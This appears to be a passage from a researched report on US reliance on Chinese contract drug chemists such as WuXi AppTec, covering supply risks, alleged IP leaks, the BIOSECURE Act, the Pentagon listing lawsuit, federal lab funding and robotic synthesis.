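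Bain's argument is stronger for the industry as a whole. Each company saved money by ordering from China, and no single order did much harm to American capacity, but together the orders helped build an industry in Shanghai that US companies now find hard to replace. NSCEB warns that losing preclinical laboratories and skilled people to China would weaken early drug development in the United States and leave it dependent on a rival. It also reports that Chinese companies' share of drug-licensing deals with at least $50 million paid upfront rose from 5% in 2022 to 42% in the first quarter of 2025. Contract work may have helped train some of the scientists behind those drugs, but the commission attributes the rise mainly to faster clinical trials and state-backed finance.

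Large drugmakers are the most likely to have made a mistake, because they could afford to keep some orders with a second contractor outside China in case they lost the first. L.E.K. Consulting reported in 2024 that companies had begun to look for backup supplies, which suggests that many had none.

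## What are the risks of relying on Chinese contractors, and would a US lab remove them?

If a political conflict cut off a drugmaker's Chinese contractor, a company without a backup would struggle to get its compounds made. Critics also worry that contractors could leak confidential molecules, and that the United States could lose the skills behind its drug industry. A US synthesis lab would help most with leaks, because clients could keep their unpatented molecules out of China. The lab would probably still buy many of its chemicals from China, and American drug-making skills depend on much more than who makes analogs.

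### Could a conflict stop the work?

*The Pharma Choke Point* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the strongest case for worrying about supply. The think tank compares medicines to rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China processes most of the world's rare earths, and when it restricted exports in 2025, some carmakers had to halt production. The think tank's announcement, *New CFR Report Outlines How the U.S. Can Reduce Its Pharmaceutical Dependence*, warns that China is able and willing to use medicines the same way.

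Doshi (2026) told a Senate committee in *America's Drug Supply Chain* that China is the only source of a key starting material for nearly 700 active ingredients used in the United States. An active ingredient is the part of a medicine that acts on the body. TechNews (2026) reports in *41% 關鍵藥品原料只能靠中國，華府警覺供應鏈過度集中風險* that China accounts for about 40% of the world's active ingredients.

But those figures describe medicines already on sale, which patients could run short of within months if China stopped exporting starting materials. If WuXi's discovery chemists stopped work, patients would still get existing medicines, but some future drugs would arrive later. The companies developing those drugs would suffer much sooner. A biotech startup with two years of funding would lose a quarter of that time if it needed six months to find new chemists and restart its syntheses.

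Such a ban would also cost China substantial export income. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), WuXi serves more than 1,000 US customers, who supply most of its revenue. A ban on contract chemistry would cost China more than one on rare earths, which bring in little export income. It would also give China less leverage, because clients can turn to laboratories in India, Europe or the United States, while rare earth buyers have few other suppliers.

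Still, Beijing seems willing to control some biotech exports. In October 2026 it proposed restrictions on technologies including cell and gene therapy platforms, according to Ya Libnan's *New alarm in US over China controlling drug supply chains* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story. Those platforms have little to do with synthesizing small molecules, but Beijing could restrict other biotech exports too.

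US government action caused the interruptions on public record so far. After the Pentagon listed WuXi as a Chinese military company in June 2026, one US customer paused all its dealings with WuXi, another put its joint projects on hold, and a supplier suspended shipments. These accounts come from declarations WuXi filed to show that the listing was hurting it, but the judge accepted them. A drugmaker therefore has reason to want a second contractor even if it thinks a Chinese export ban is unlikely.

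WuXi says it can make supply safer by building in the United States. In an interview for *How WuXi AppTec is battling the Biosecure Act* (Usdin, 2024), Richard Connell, the company's president for the US and Europe, agreed that the US should bring supply chains home. He pointed to the 1980s, when Congress encouraged Japanese carmakers to build American factories instead of banning their cars.

WuXi has nearly finished a $600 million manufacturing site in Delaware, which could keep running during a Chinese export ban, at least until it ran out of chemicals. But WuXi's US operations are small, and most of its clients' work would stop if its Chinese laboratories stopped operating. In early 2024 it reported ten US facilities and about 1,900 US employees. By mid-2026 it had six US facilities and roughly 450 US employees, about one in 80 of its staff.

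### Have contractors leaked clients' secrets?

Clients often have to show contractors structures they haven't yet patented, and a rival that learned one could file a patent application first or start work on something similar. The contractor's chemists also learn which analogs were hard to make and, if they test the compounds too, which ones failed, and that knowledge could save a rival months.

The most serious public allegation is that WuXi transferred a US client's intellectual property to the Chinese authorities without consent. US intelligence officials told about a dozen senators this in a classified briefing in late February 2024, according to two anonymous sources cited by Reuters that March. The Hans India reprinted the Reuters story as *China's WuXi AppTec shared US client's data with Beijing*. The sources didn't name the client or describe the information. The FBI, the State Department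 and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence led the briefing and declined to comment.

WuXi said it was not aware of any unauthorized transfer of a US client's data or intellectual property to China. The company told BioSpace in *WuXi AppTec Shared Client IP with Beijing, Say US Intelligence Officials* that neither the US government nor any customer had raised the allegation with it, and it offered to respond to specific claims. Connell later told Usdin that no government had ever approached WuXi for customers' intellectual property. He also objected that the story came from a single news outlet.

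Congressional sources independently confirmed to Usdin that the three agencies had briefed senators on Chinese biotech companies. They did not describe what the officials had said, so their account does not corroborate the accusation.

The trade group BIO had opposed naming WuXi in the bill before Congress, but by mid-March it supported the legislation and WuXi had left the group. Lawmakers or their staff had told BIO they had worrying information about WuXi and the Chinese government, again without giving details. The secret evidence may have persuaded BIO, but the group was also under heavy political pressure. A House committee chairman had suggested to the attorney general that BIO might be acting as an unregistered foreign agent, BioSpace reported.

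Nobody appears to have published the client's name or any document showing a transfer since then. When the Pentagon had to justify listing WuXi in 2026, it cited a supposed Chinese state shareholding and studies at Chinese hospitals, but not the leak. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Pentagon had probably misread its sources on every point and noted that the Pentagon had identified no classified intelligence. The judge did not find that WuXi was free of security concerns. The Pentagon has since taken WuXi off the list, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026).

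The alleged theft has not been established. An anonymous account of a secret briefing is weak evidence, and it seems somewhat weaker after more than two years without any public support. Officials may have stayed silent only to protect an intelligence source.

US officials and members of Congress say that China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to hand over any information the government requests. This is a better argument than one that depends on a past theft. WuXi told Usdin that the authorities had never requested proprietary data from it under that law. That is somewhat reassuring, but WuXi can't promise that no request will come, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse one or tell its clients about it.

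WuXi also has a strong commercial reason to protect secrets, because one proven leak could frighten many of its more than 4,000 customers. Clients audit its security, and its employees sign nondisclosure agreements. These measures probably work well against a careless or dishonest employee, but much less well against a government.

A US laboratory with no Chinese parent company would put a client's chemical structures beyond the ordinary reach of Chinese law. Secrecy matters most at this stage, before patent offices publish the application, normally 18 months after the first filing. Hackers and departing employees could still steal data in California, and a client would have to trust the contractor, particularly one that trains AI models on its experiments.

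### How much did contract work help China's drug industry?

Weil argues more broadly that the United States let its capabilities in solar panels and drones move to China and is now doing the same in drugs.

China's drug industry has grown fast. Chinese companies signed 48% of the world's drug licensing deals worth at least $50 million in 2025, compared with none in 2020, according to a House Select Committee on China letter quoted in Devdiscourse's *Select Committee warns of China's state-led push to dominate global biotechnology industry*. In these deals, one company buys the right to develop and sell another's drug. The committee's *Moolenaar Calls to Restrict American Investment in China's Biotechnology Companies* (2026) cites a $15 billion agreement between Bristol Myers Squibb and Hengrui, a Chinese drugmaker.

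Licensing figures probably overstate China's share of new drugs, because large US companies develop many of their own and often buy small American biotech companies outright. A count of new drugs is a better measure. Bloomberg News reported in 2025 that more than 1,250 had entered development in China the year before, compared with about 1,440 in the United States.

Contract chemistry may have contributed to this by training chemists and supporting local suppliers. Some of those chemists later joined or founded drug companies. A new company in Shanghai could also hire the same contractors as one in Boston.

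The timing suggests that training through contract work wasn't enough by itself to cause the rise in large licensing deals by Chinese companies. WuXi was already a large contractor in 2007, but Chinese companies were still signing almost no such deals in 2020. China reformed its drug regulator from 2015, and Hong Kong's stock exchange opened to biotech companies without revenue in 2018. Both changes came shortly before the rise. Training takes years to produce results, so the delay doesn't rule out a large role for contract work, but it makes other causes look more important.

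India also has a large contract chemistry industry, but its companies have licensed far fewer new drugs to Western drugmakers than Chinese companies have. If doing other companies' chemistry were enough to create an inventive drug industry, India should have one similar in size to China's.

Many of the drugs that Chinese companies license out also depend little on analog synthesis. Pfizer's 2025 agreement with the Chinese company 3SBio, for instance, was for an antibody. Cells make antibodies, so contract chemists have a much smaller role in developing them than in developing pills.

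NSCEB attributes the rise mainly to faster clinical trials and state-backed finance, but it now also emphasizes licensing deals. According to Ya Libnan, it examined 57 deals made between the start of 2023 and October 2026 and found that drugmakers were making them earlier in drug discovery. Chinese partners therefore received know-how in developing and selling drugs as well as money. If NSCEB is right, licensing deals would remain an important way for Chinese companies to gain this know-how even if analog synthesis moved to California.

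Contract work therefore probably helped China's drug industry grow, but it was probably not the main cause of the industry's rise. Nobody seems to have measured how many inventors of licensed Chinese drugs once worked for contractors, which would be one way to test this.

### Does the solar comparison hold?

Weil's comparison has some merit. Researchers at Bell Labs in New Jersey built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, yet China now makes more than 80% of the world's panels. DJI of Shenzhen dominates the market for consumer drones, and its California competitor 3D Robotics gave up making them in 2016.

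However, a solar factory learns to make panels more cheaply by making the same one millions of times, while a contractor gains less from repetition because nearly every analog is different. Once Chinese panels were cheaper, American makers had little else to offer. In drug synthesis, the client normally owns the molecules it pays for. If it buys 1,000 analogs from WuXi, it can patent the best one, and WuXi can't sell a cheaper copy in the United States until the patent expires.

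The solar comparison fits active ingredients much better. Factories make these in bulk to a fixed recipe, and buyers choose largely on price. Doshi blames US companies for putting low cost ahead of resilience, and China for subsidizing its producers, tolerating pollution and driving down prices. Critics say much the same happened in solar.

A US synthesis lab could still have to buy its chemical building blocks from China. American drone companies may face the same problem with motors and batteries because the suppliers are there.

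The skills argument is also in tension with Warp's own plan. Young medicinal chemists have traditionally learned by making analogs, and a fully automated laboratory would need few chemists to do that work. If Warp succeeds, the United States would regain the capacity to make these compounds but few of the jobs in which people learn to make them. The knowledge would be in Warp's software and a small staff, so other American companies couldn't easily acquire it by hiring.

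### One analog's inputs

To make one of the 300 analogs in the earlier example, chemists need the core, an amine for the amide coupling and a boronic acid for the Suzuki coupling, as well as a palladium catalyst, a coupling reagent, solvents and silica for purification.

A chemist in South San Francisco might order a gram of the boronic acid from an American catalog company. That company may have made it or repackaged material from a manufacturer in China or India. The manufacturer probably started with a simpler ring-shaped molecule carrying a bromine atom, which it may have bought from another chemical company. Producers extract the bromine from brines in Israel, Jordan, China and Arkansas, and the carbon ring usually comes from petroleum.

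The other inputs often come from outside the US. Most newly mined palladium comes from Russia and South Africa. Common amide coupling reagents contain fluorine, which producers obtain mainly from the mineral fluorspar. China mines more than half of the world's fluorspar. The core is usually specific to the project, so the client may have ordered it from a contractor in China before Warp received the job.

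The chemist could keep working for some time if these supplies stopped, because analogs require very little material. Ten milligrams of an analog with a molecular weight of 400 is 25 micromoles. If half the amine ends up in the product, making that much takes 50 micromoles of amine, or 7.5 milligrams if the amine's molecular weight is 150. One gram of the amine is enough for more than 130 analogs. A laboratory could store the 35 building blocks for all 300 analogs in a small cabinet.

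But a team chooses its next building blocks after seeing the latest results, so it can't stock everything it will want. Warp could keep a few thousand common ones and synthesize some of the rest at US costs. It could also buy from suppliers outside China, though one of the largest, Enamine, has its main laboratories in Kyiv, where war is a risk.

A US laboratory's overall exposure to Chinese suppliers is hard to estimate because there doesn't seem to be a public figure for the share of research building blocks that come only from China. TechNews reports that the share is nearly 41% for the key starting materials of US-approved drugs, but these are bulk materials for marketed medicines. Research building blocks are a different market, with far more products and far smaller orders.

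### After the analog

The client also needs animal studies before human trials can start, and many drugmakers buy these from Chinese contractors too. A client that leaves WuXi can buy them from American companies such as Charles River Laboratories, though often at a higher price.

The supply of some research animals has been a bottleneck that a US synthesis lab would not have relieved. China was the main foreign source of research monkeys for US laboratories until it stopped exporting them in early 2020, during the Covid pandemic. China did not impose the ban to put pressure on the United States, but US buyers had to turn to other countries, especially Cambodia, and prices rose sharply.

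US drugmakers also run clinical trials in China. In June 2026 House investigators asked Merck, AbbVie, Eli Lilly, Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb about their trials there, and the concerns included exposure of intellectual property, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). A company that made all its analogs in California could still face those questions if it ran trials in China.

Manufacturing is probably the largest dependence that would remain. If a million people take 100 milligrams of a drug every day, factories must make 36.5 metric tons of the active ingredient a year, and a client couldn't fit many years' supply of the starting materials in a cabinet. A Chinese manufacturer would also learn the drug's structure and how to make it, although the client would normally have filed its main patent application by then.

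A company that leaves WuXi's discovery chemists could therefore return to WuXi a few years later, when it needs kilograms of a compound instead of milligrams. It could choose an American or European manufacturer, but Warp's robots wouldn't lower that manufacturer's prices.

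## What have US policymakers done about Chinese drug contractors?

Congress has passed a law to keep federal money from reaching certain foreign biotechnology suppliers, but its restrictions may not begin until 2028 and may never apply to WuXi AppTec. The Pentagon listed WuXi as a Chinese military company in June 2026 and removed it in November, after a judge ruled that the listing was probably unlawful. The government also funds some automated labs, mostly for public research.

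### What the BIOSECURE Act bars

President Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act on 18 December 2025 as Section 851 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The Act limits how people can use federal money once the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has named a supplier a "biotechnology company of concern", but it doesn't forbid anyone to hire a Chinese laboratory. The full text appears in Counsel Stack's *Protests*.

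The Act contains four main prohibitions:

- Federal agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a company of concern.
- Agencies may not sign, extend or renew a contract with a business that uses such equipment or services to carry out that contract.
- Recipients of federal grants and loans may not spend the money on such equipment or services.
- Recipients also may not spend it on hiring another business that relies on them. The wording here is hard to follow, but the purpose seems to be to stop people from buying through a middleman.

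The rule for federal contractors covers only their work under the federal contract. A drugmaker that develops a vaccine for the Pentagon could still hire WuXi to make analogs for an unrelated cancer drug.

The Act also doesn't cover the largest flow of federal money to drug companies. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"* that the Act doesn't apply to reimbursement under Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. A company can therefore develop a drug with WuXi's help and still have Medicare pay for it.

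Making an analog may not count as a biotechnology service. The Act defines these services largely in terms of "biological materials", which it doesn't define. Testing a compound on liver enzymes or living cells clearly involves biological materials, but joining two chemicals in a flask may not. A company could therefore argue that it may use grant money to buy untested analogs from a company of concern. Few companies would want to risk a grant on that argument, and OMB may settle the question when it issues guidance.

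### How a supplier becomes a company of concern

OMB can most easily designate a Chinese contractor that is on the Section 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of companies it says are tied to China's military. A listed company qualifies if it has any involvement in biotechnology equipment or services.

OMB can also designate a company that the Pentagon hasn't listed, but it then has to establish much more. It must find that the company is under the direction or control of a foreign adversary's government, or operates on its behalf. (The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.) It must also find that the company threatens US national security for at least one of these reasons:

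- it does joint research with the adversary's military, security forces or intelligence agencies, or has their support or some other affiliation with them;
- it gives the adversary's government genetic or similar biological data obtained through its equipment or services;
- it obtains such data from people without their informed consent.

Stealing a client's molecules is not one of these reasons. If the allegation that WuXi gave a client's intellectual property to Beijing were proven, OMB could use it as evidence that WuXi works for the Chinese government, but it would still need one of the three reasons above. Congress seems to have written this part of the Act mainly with genetic data in mind. A contractor that only synthesizes analogs handles no patients' DNA, so OMB would probably have to rely on ties to the military or the security services.

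A subsidiary doesn't automatically share its parent company's designation, because OMB has to find that it meets the same tests of government control and security risk. But Inside Government Contracts' *What the Updated 1260H List Means for Biotechnology Procurement* (2026) warned in June that officials might read WuXi AppTec's listing to include companies it wholly owns or controls, and that OMB could add other WuXi companies separately.

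In September 2024, the House passed H.R. 8333, which named five companies of concern (Congressional Record, *BIOSECURE Act*). They were WuXi AppTec, the protein-drug maker WuXi Biologics, and the gene-sequencing companies BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics. The Senate never passed the bill. The version that later became law names none of the five, according to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026).

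This change mattered a great deal to WuXi. A court can suspend an agency's decision if the agency misread its evidence, as the Pentagon apparently did in 2026, but Congress doesn't have to justify a statute with evidence in the same way. If the 2024 bill had become law, WuXi would have needed a constitutional argument to get its name removed, and those are usually much harder to win.

### When the restrictions would start

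OMB has to publish its first list of biotechnology companies of concern by 18 December 2026. It does not appear to have done so as of 5 December, so no supplier, including WuXi, has that designation yet.

Publishing the list won't start the restrictions. OMB must first issue guidance, and officials must then revise the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. If each step takes all the time the Act allows, the dates are as follows:

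| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OMB publishes its list | One year after enactment | 18 December 2026 |
| OMB issues guidance | 180 days after the list | 16 June 2027 |
| Officials revise the purchasing rules | One year after the guidance | 16 June 2028 |
| Restrictions begin for suppliers on the Section 1260H list | 60 days after the revision | 15 August 2028 |
| Restrictions begin for other suppliers | 90 days after the revision | 14 September 2028 |
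| Exemption for older contracts ends | Five years after the revision | 16 June 2033 |

*Wuxi Apptec seeks immediate relief from US listing* (Serebrov, 2026) also gives mid-2028 as the expected start of the five-year period, though officials could act sooner or miss a deadline.

The exemption for older contracts covers contracts signed before the restrictions begin, even if they are signed after OMB names the supplier. It also covers options already negotiated in those contracts. A federal contractor could sign a long agreement with WuXi in 2027 and use it until 2033.

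However, the exemption covers only two of the four prohibitions. It protects businesses that use a company of concern while carrying out a federal contract, and grant recipients that hire such businesses. It doesn't protect an agency that buys directly from a company of concern, or a grant recipient that pays one with grant money. Summaries that describe a five-year exemption for existing contracts can therefore mislead small biotech companies that rely partly on grants.

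The 2024 bill would have exempted older contracts with the named companies until 1 January 2032. A 2025 draft did not exempt contracts with companies on the Section 1260H list, according to Arnold & Porter's *Congress Revisits the BIOSECURE Act* (2025). The final law restored the exemption, which would last more than a year longer than under the 2024 bill, based on the dates in the table.

### Two biotech companies

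Suppose a biotech company has a $2 million grant from the National Institutes of Health and pays WuXi $1 million a year for ten chemists. Suppose also that the Pentagon puts WuXi back on its list, OMB then designates WuXi, and every later step takes the full time allowed.

Starting 15 August 2028, the company can no longer use grant money to pay WuXi, even under a contract it signed in 2026.

The company might still violate the Act if it paid WuXi with its investors' money and spent the grant on its own biologists, because the Act also forbids spending grant money to "use" a service from a company of concern. The Act leaves unclear whether biologists on the grant would be using WuXi's service if they tested analogs that WuXi made. A cautious company would either keep its WuXi compounds out of the grant project or move the chemistry elsewhere.

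The company might instead hire an American contractor that sends the synthesis to WuXi. If it signs that contract before the restrictions begin, the exemption probably protects the arrangement until June 2033. If it signs later, it probably can't use the grant. The agency that awarded the grant could waive the rules with OMB's approval, but a waiver lasts at most a year, plus one possible 180-day extension.

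The Act doesn't restrict a company that has the same WuXi contract but no federal money. That company can keep ordering analogs from WuXi after 2028, sign new contracts and take the resulting drug into human trials.

Federal purchasing rules could affect the second company if it sells the drug directly to the Department of Veterans Affairs. By then, its manufacturer would probably matter more than the laboratory that made the early analogs, because the company would be using the manufacturer's services to fill the order. Medicaid normally covers a drugmaker's products only if the company has an agreement with Veterans Affairs, but the Act lets a company keep its coverage if the BIOSECURE restrictions are what kept it from signing.

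The second company may still want to leave WuXi because it might apply for a grant next year, or hope to sell itself to a drugmaker with federal contracts. Leaving would be a business decision, and the company would have years to make it. In June, after the Pentagon listed WuXi, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts and make contingency plans if their WuXi work was tied to federal contracts, grants or loans.

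The Act therefore might force only a fairly small group of Warp's potential clients to change suppliers. It would also let them use grant money to hire a laboratory in India instead of an American one.

### WuXi's five months on the Pentagon's list

A company on the Section 1260H list can't get new Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon also can't hire a business whose lobbyist represents a listed company. These penalties would hardly have affected WuXi, which sells to drug companies. The listing mattered more because it damaged WuXi's reputation and made the company eligible for OMB's list.

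WuXi had spent nearly two years trying to stay off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Its representatives briefed Pentagon officials in August 2024, and the January 2025 list left WuXi out. By then, Congress had widened the definition of a Chinese military company to include those "affiliated with" the military or certain state bodies. In October 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to congressional committees that the Pentagon should add WuXi. WuXi, unaware of the letter, met Pentagon officials again in November.

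On 13 February 2026, the Pentagon released a list that included WuXi, then had it withdrawn about an hour later. On 8 June, WuXi wrote to Feinberg to dispute the February claims. Hours later, the Pentagon posted a new list with WuXi on it.

The Department of Defense (2026) published the official notice in the Federal Register on 10 June. It justified listing WuXi in one sentence, identical to the one in February. The sentence described WuXi as indirectly owned by the agency that supervises China's state-owned companies, and indirectly affiliated with China's defense-industry agency and the People's Liberation Army.

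WuXi AppTec sued the next day, asking the court in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) to block the designation as unlawful. On 29 June, WuXi requested a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the designation while the case continued. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia heard arguments on 22 July and granted the injunction on 7 August.

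The Pentagon had explained its reasons in an internal report, which WuXi first saw during the lawsuit. The report made separate findings about ownership, the defense-industry agency and the army. Since the Pentagon argued that any one finding was enough to justify the listing, WuXi had to cast doubt on all three.

The Pentagon's report stated that a fund tied to AVIC, a state-owned aviation company, held 5.32% of WuXi. But according to the report's sources, WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund's portfolio. WuXi calculated that a 5.32% stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets at the end of that year. It put the fund's real holding at about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company. Boasberg didn't need to rely on WuXi's figures because the mistake was plain from the Pentagon's own sources.

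The other two findings came from a table of research approvals that China's science ministry issued in October 2022. According to the Pentagon, WuXi had received approval to run studies with universities under the defense-industry agency and with an army hospital. The table listed drug companies and others as the applicants, and WuXi or its subsidiaries only as a "third-party laboratory". Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, was the applicant for the army hospital study.

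The University of Michigan appeared in the same table because it had applied to run research at a Peking University hospital. Peking University was one of the institutions the Pentagon had cited against WuXi. Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

These are basic errors, and the timing may help explain them. In October 2025, Feinberg recommended listing WuXi, but the report justifying the listing is dated 29 May 2026. The Pentagon may have decided first and looked for evidence afterward, though it could also have had earlier drafts that never became public.

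Boasberg decided only that WuXi was likely to win. He left open whether a tiny shareholding could ever count as indirect ownership, and whether laboratory work on a study at a university hospital could count as a close association with the university. He also doubted that the law allows a listing for "indirect" affiliation, but didn't rule on it. The injunction left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again if it described its evidence accurately and explained why that evidence met the legal test.

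The Pentagon took three months to remove WuXi from its list of Chinese military companies. Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026) reports that WuXi announced the decision on 9 November. The Federal Register notice of 10 November stated that the removal complied with the court's order and was "without prejudice" to relisting WuXi on other grounds, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the same wording. So the Pentagon hasn't conceded that it was wrong about WuXi.

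### Could OMB still designate WuXi?

Removal from the Pentagon's list closes the easiest way for OMB to designate WuXi. The Act has another pathway that doesn't require a Section 1260H listing, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* explains. Boasberg called a listing "necessary" for designation, but he was describing only one part of the Act. The ruling still matters for WuXi's chances, as Ropes & Gray (2026) noted in August, because OMB itself would now have to show government control and a security risk.

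That looks difficult on the public evidence. WuXi's founder and controlling shareholder, Ge Li, is a US citizen, as are most of its directors and executive managers. OMB could argue that China's National Intelligence Law makes every Chinese company subject to government direction. Even if a court accepted this, OMB would need evidence of military ties or misuse of biological data, and the evidence of military ties that the Pentagon offered in June did not hold up. OMB could hold classified evidence, but the Pentagon didn't claim to have any in its own case.

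OMB must also follow a slower procedure for a company that isn't on the Pentagon's list. It has to notify the company, give it 90 days to respond, and review the response before making the designation public. To give WuXi the full 90 days before the list is due, OMB would have needed to notify it by 19 September. Outsiders may not know whether it did. If it didn't, WuXi will probably be missing from the first list unless the Pentagon relists it very soon.

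OMB's first list might then do little to move analog synthesis out of China. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Pentagon's list also includes BGI and MGI companies and Novogene, all in gene sequencing. They are obvious candidates for OMB's list, but drugmakers don't hire them for medicinal chemistry.

Even if the first list leaves WuXi out, OMB could add it later. OMB must review the list at least once a year, using names that the Pentagon suggests. A client about to start a two-year project with WuXi therefore can't rule out a designation partway through. Because of that uncertainty, Warp might win some clients whom the Act doesn't affect.

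### Public money for American laboratories

The BIOSECURE Act doesn't pay for any American replacement. It authorizes no additional money, even for the agencies that have to carry it out.

In April 2025, NSCEB, the congressional biotechnology commission, recommended that the government spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years. Its proposals included an investment fund for startups and a network of plants where companies could learn to make bio-based products at larger scale. Warp might be able to apply to such a fund, but the plants would be little help to a business that makes milligrams of drug compounds by chemical synthesis.

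A proposal for "cloud laboratories" comes closer to Warp's plan. Researchers would send instructions over the internet, and automated equipment would run the experiments. The commission wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF) to set up a network of these labs. In 2025 the NSF offered up to $100 million for such a network, less than half of what Warp raised from private investors in a single round.

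Federal agencies had paid for automated chemistry before then. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Make-It program to develop machines that synthesize small molecules. In 2020, the NSF awarded $20 million to an institute led by the University of Illinois that combines AI with automated synthesis. These projects support research and train people Warp might hire, but they don't sell thousands of analogs to drug companies.

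The Trump administration has also made AI-run laboratories part of its science policy. In November 2025 the president ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI to speed up research. The order gave the department 240 days to review robotic labs at the national laboratories and other federal research facilities, but provided no funding itself. According to Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions and New Opportunities* (2025), the defense act that contains the BIOSECURE Act also treats biotechnology as a national security priority for the Pentagon, which could lead to more funding.

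In July 2026, news reports described a $5 billion plan for AI drug research. The plan could bring Warp customers if it pays for making and testing compounds. Even if it pays mostly for computing, it could increase demand for synthesis, because AI models could generate more molecules for chemists to make.

Much of the federal effort to bring drug supply back to the US concerns medicines already on sale. In August 2025, for example, Trump ordered officials to fill a reserve with a six-month supply of the active ingredients for about 26 critical drugs, but the reserve wouldn't help a startup that had lost its Chinese contract chemists.

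A subsidy covering the price gap between US and Chinese chemists would help Warp more directly. At the 2015 rates for process chemists, a program needing 20 chemist-years cost about $2 million more in the United States than in China. Subsidizing 100 such programs would cost roughly $200 million, about twice the NSF's offer for cloud laboratories. No federal program appears to offer such a subsidy. The subsidy would also be an expensive way to improve security if those programs could have moved to India for less.

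State money can go to the Chinese contractors. Delaware agreed in 2021 to give WuXi grants toward its Middletown factory, which is now close to opening (Owens, 2026, *Middletown pharma plant co. removed from Pentagon blacklist*). States often tie such grants to the number of jobs a project creates. A robotic laboratory would have trouble competing for them, since Warp's plan depends on employing few people per compound.

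Policymakers have so far responded to US dependence on Chinese contractors, but no federal or state official appears to have commented publicly on Warp by name. Government grants or contracts could still become important to the company.

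## Can robots make drug compounds today?

Robots can make many of the analogs a lead-optimization team wants, as long as the final reaction is common and the ingredients dissolve. In three published trials from 2025 and 2026, robots successfully made between 56% and 78% of the attempted compounds, though the researchers counted success differently. Chemists still make most compounds that need a long or unusual route.

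### Earlier robotic labs

Eli Lilly opened a robotic laboratory in San Diego in January 2020 to design, make and test drug compounds in one place. Eli Lilly (2020) called it the first cloud laboratory to combine automated biology and chemistry. Scientists ordered experiments through software from Strateos, which ran the lab. Technicians loaded the samples, and a magnetic track carried them between more than 100 instruments.

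Muenz reports in *Innovations in Lab Automation* that people touched the samples only when loading and collecting them. One of Lilly's automation scientists said that a design cycle that used to take several weeks now took days or hours. But he said this in a video made shortly after the launch, when the lab had little track record.

Four years later, in September, the contract research organization Arctoris (2024) announced that it had bought most of the lab's equipment from Lilly and moved it to Oxford, England. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris* lists new modules for biochemistry, screening and cell biology, but none for synthesis. It doesn't give Lilly's reasons for selling, so the sale is only weak evidence that Lilly was disappointed with the lab's chemistry.

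Several startups also tried to automate chemistry between 2019 and 2021. In Pharma Manufacturing's *Turning molecule making into a digital workflow* (2025), University of Glasgow chemist Lee Cronin says they spent heavily on robots, ran out of money and couldn't do the job "because chemistry was too hard". He blames corrosive chemicals, complex software and expensive robots, and adds that cheap chemistry from India and China left little reason to keep trying. Cronin founded a company that sells a different approach, so he has an interest in this account.

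University groups built machines for narrower purposes. *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis through high-throughput tools* describes a mobile robot that carried samples between eight stations for eight days in a search for better ways to make hydrogen from water. The robot took two years to develop and didn't make drugs. The review describes most synthesis platforms as expensive, bulky and slow to adapt to a new procedure. Two academic machines did become the basis of drug-chemistry companies. Cronin's led to Chemify, and Martin Burke's, at the University of Illinois, led to Excelsior Sciences.

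### Workcells that copy the bench

A workcell is a station where robots and instruments carry out a fixed set of laboratory steps. The most direct kind of workcell uses the same batch methods as a chemist. A robot weighs the ingredients into a vial, replaces the air with nitrogen, heats and shakes the mixture, and then does the work-up.

The manufacturer Chemspeed sells a workcell that can run 24, 48 or 96 reactions at once at temperatures from −20 to 150°C, according to its *High throughput library synthesis reaction screening with online NMR*. That range covers most of the conditions in medicinal chemistry papers, so a laboratory can start from recipes it already knows. But the machine has to do everything the recipe calls for, including jobs that are easy for people but awkward for robots, such as scraping a sticky solid out of a vial. Warp plans a similar system, with robotic arms connected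 to ordinary instruments, but it wants the arms to learn some of their movements from chemists.

Some laboratories run reactions in smaller batches instead. The Polish company Molecule.one (2025) runs most of its reactions in plates with 96 wells, each holding 10 to 100 microliters, and uses only a few sets of conditions. One of its chemists says the team routinely sets up more reactions in a day than he used to in five years.

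At a typical concentration of 0.1 moles per liter, a 10-microliter reaction makes at most 0.4 milligrams of a compound with a molecular weight of 400. That is enough to show whether a reaction works, but after purification it is often too little for a full set of drug tests. Small-scale results also need checking. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Molecule.one's AI used such a laboratory to improve a difficult reaction, chemists repeated representative examples by hand at a larger scale, R&D World reports.

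### Continuous flow

In a continuous-flow system, pumps push dissolved chemicals through a narrow tube, where they mix and react. The tube's volume and the pumping speed set the reaction time. In a tube that holds 10 milliliters, liquid moving at half a milliliter a minute has 20 minutes to react. Another pump further along the tube can add the reagent for the next reaction.

Flow gives good control of temperature, and because little material is hot at any moment, chemists can use reactions that would be dangerous in a large flask. It suits fast reactions best. At the same pumping speed, the 15-hour amide coupling described earlier would need a tube holding 450 milliliters, unless chemists could speed it up by running it hotter. A solid that forms partway through can block the tube. The solvent and anything left over from the first reaction also carry over into the second.

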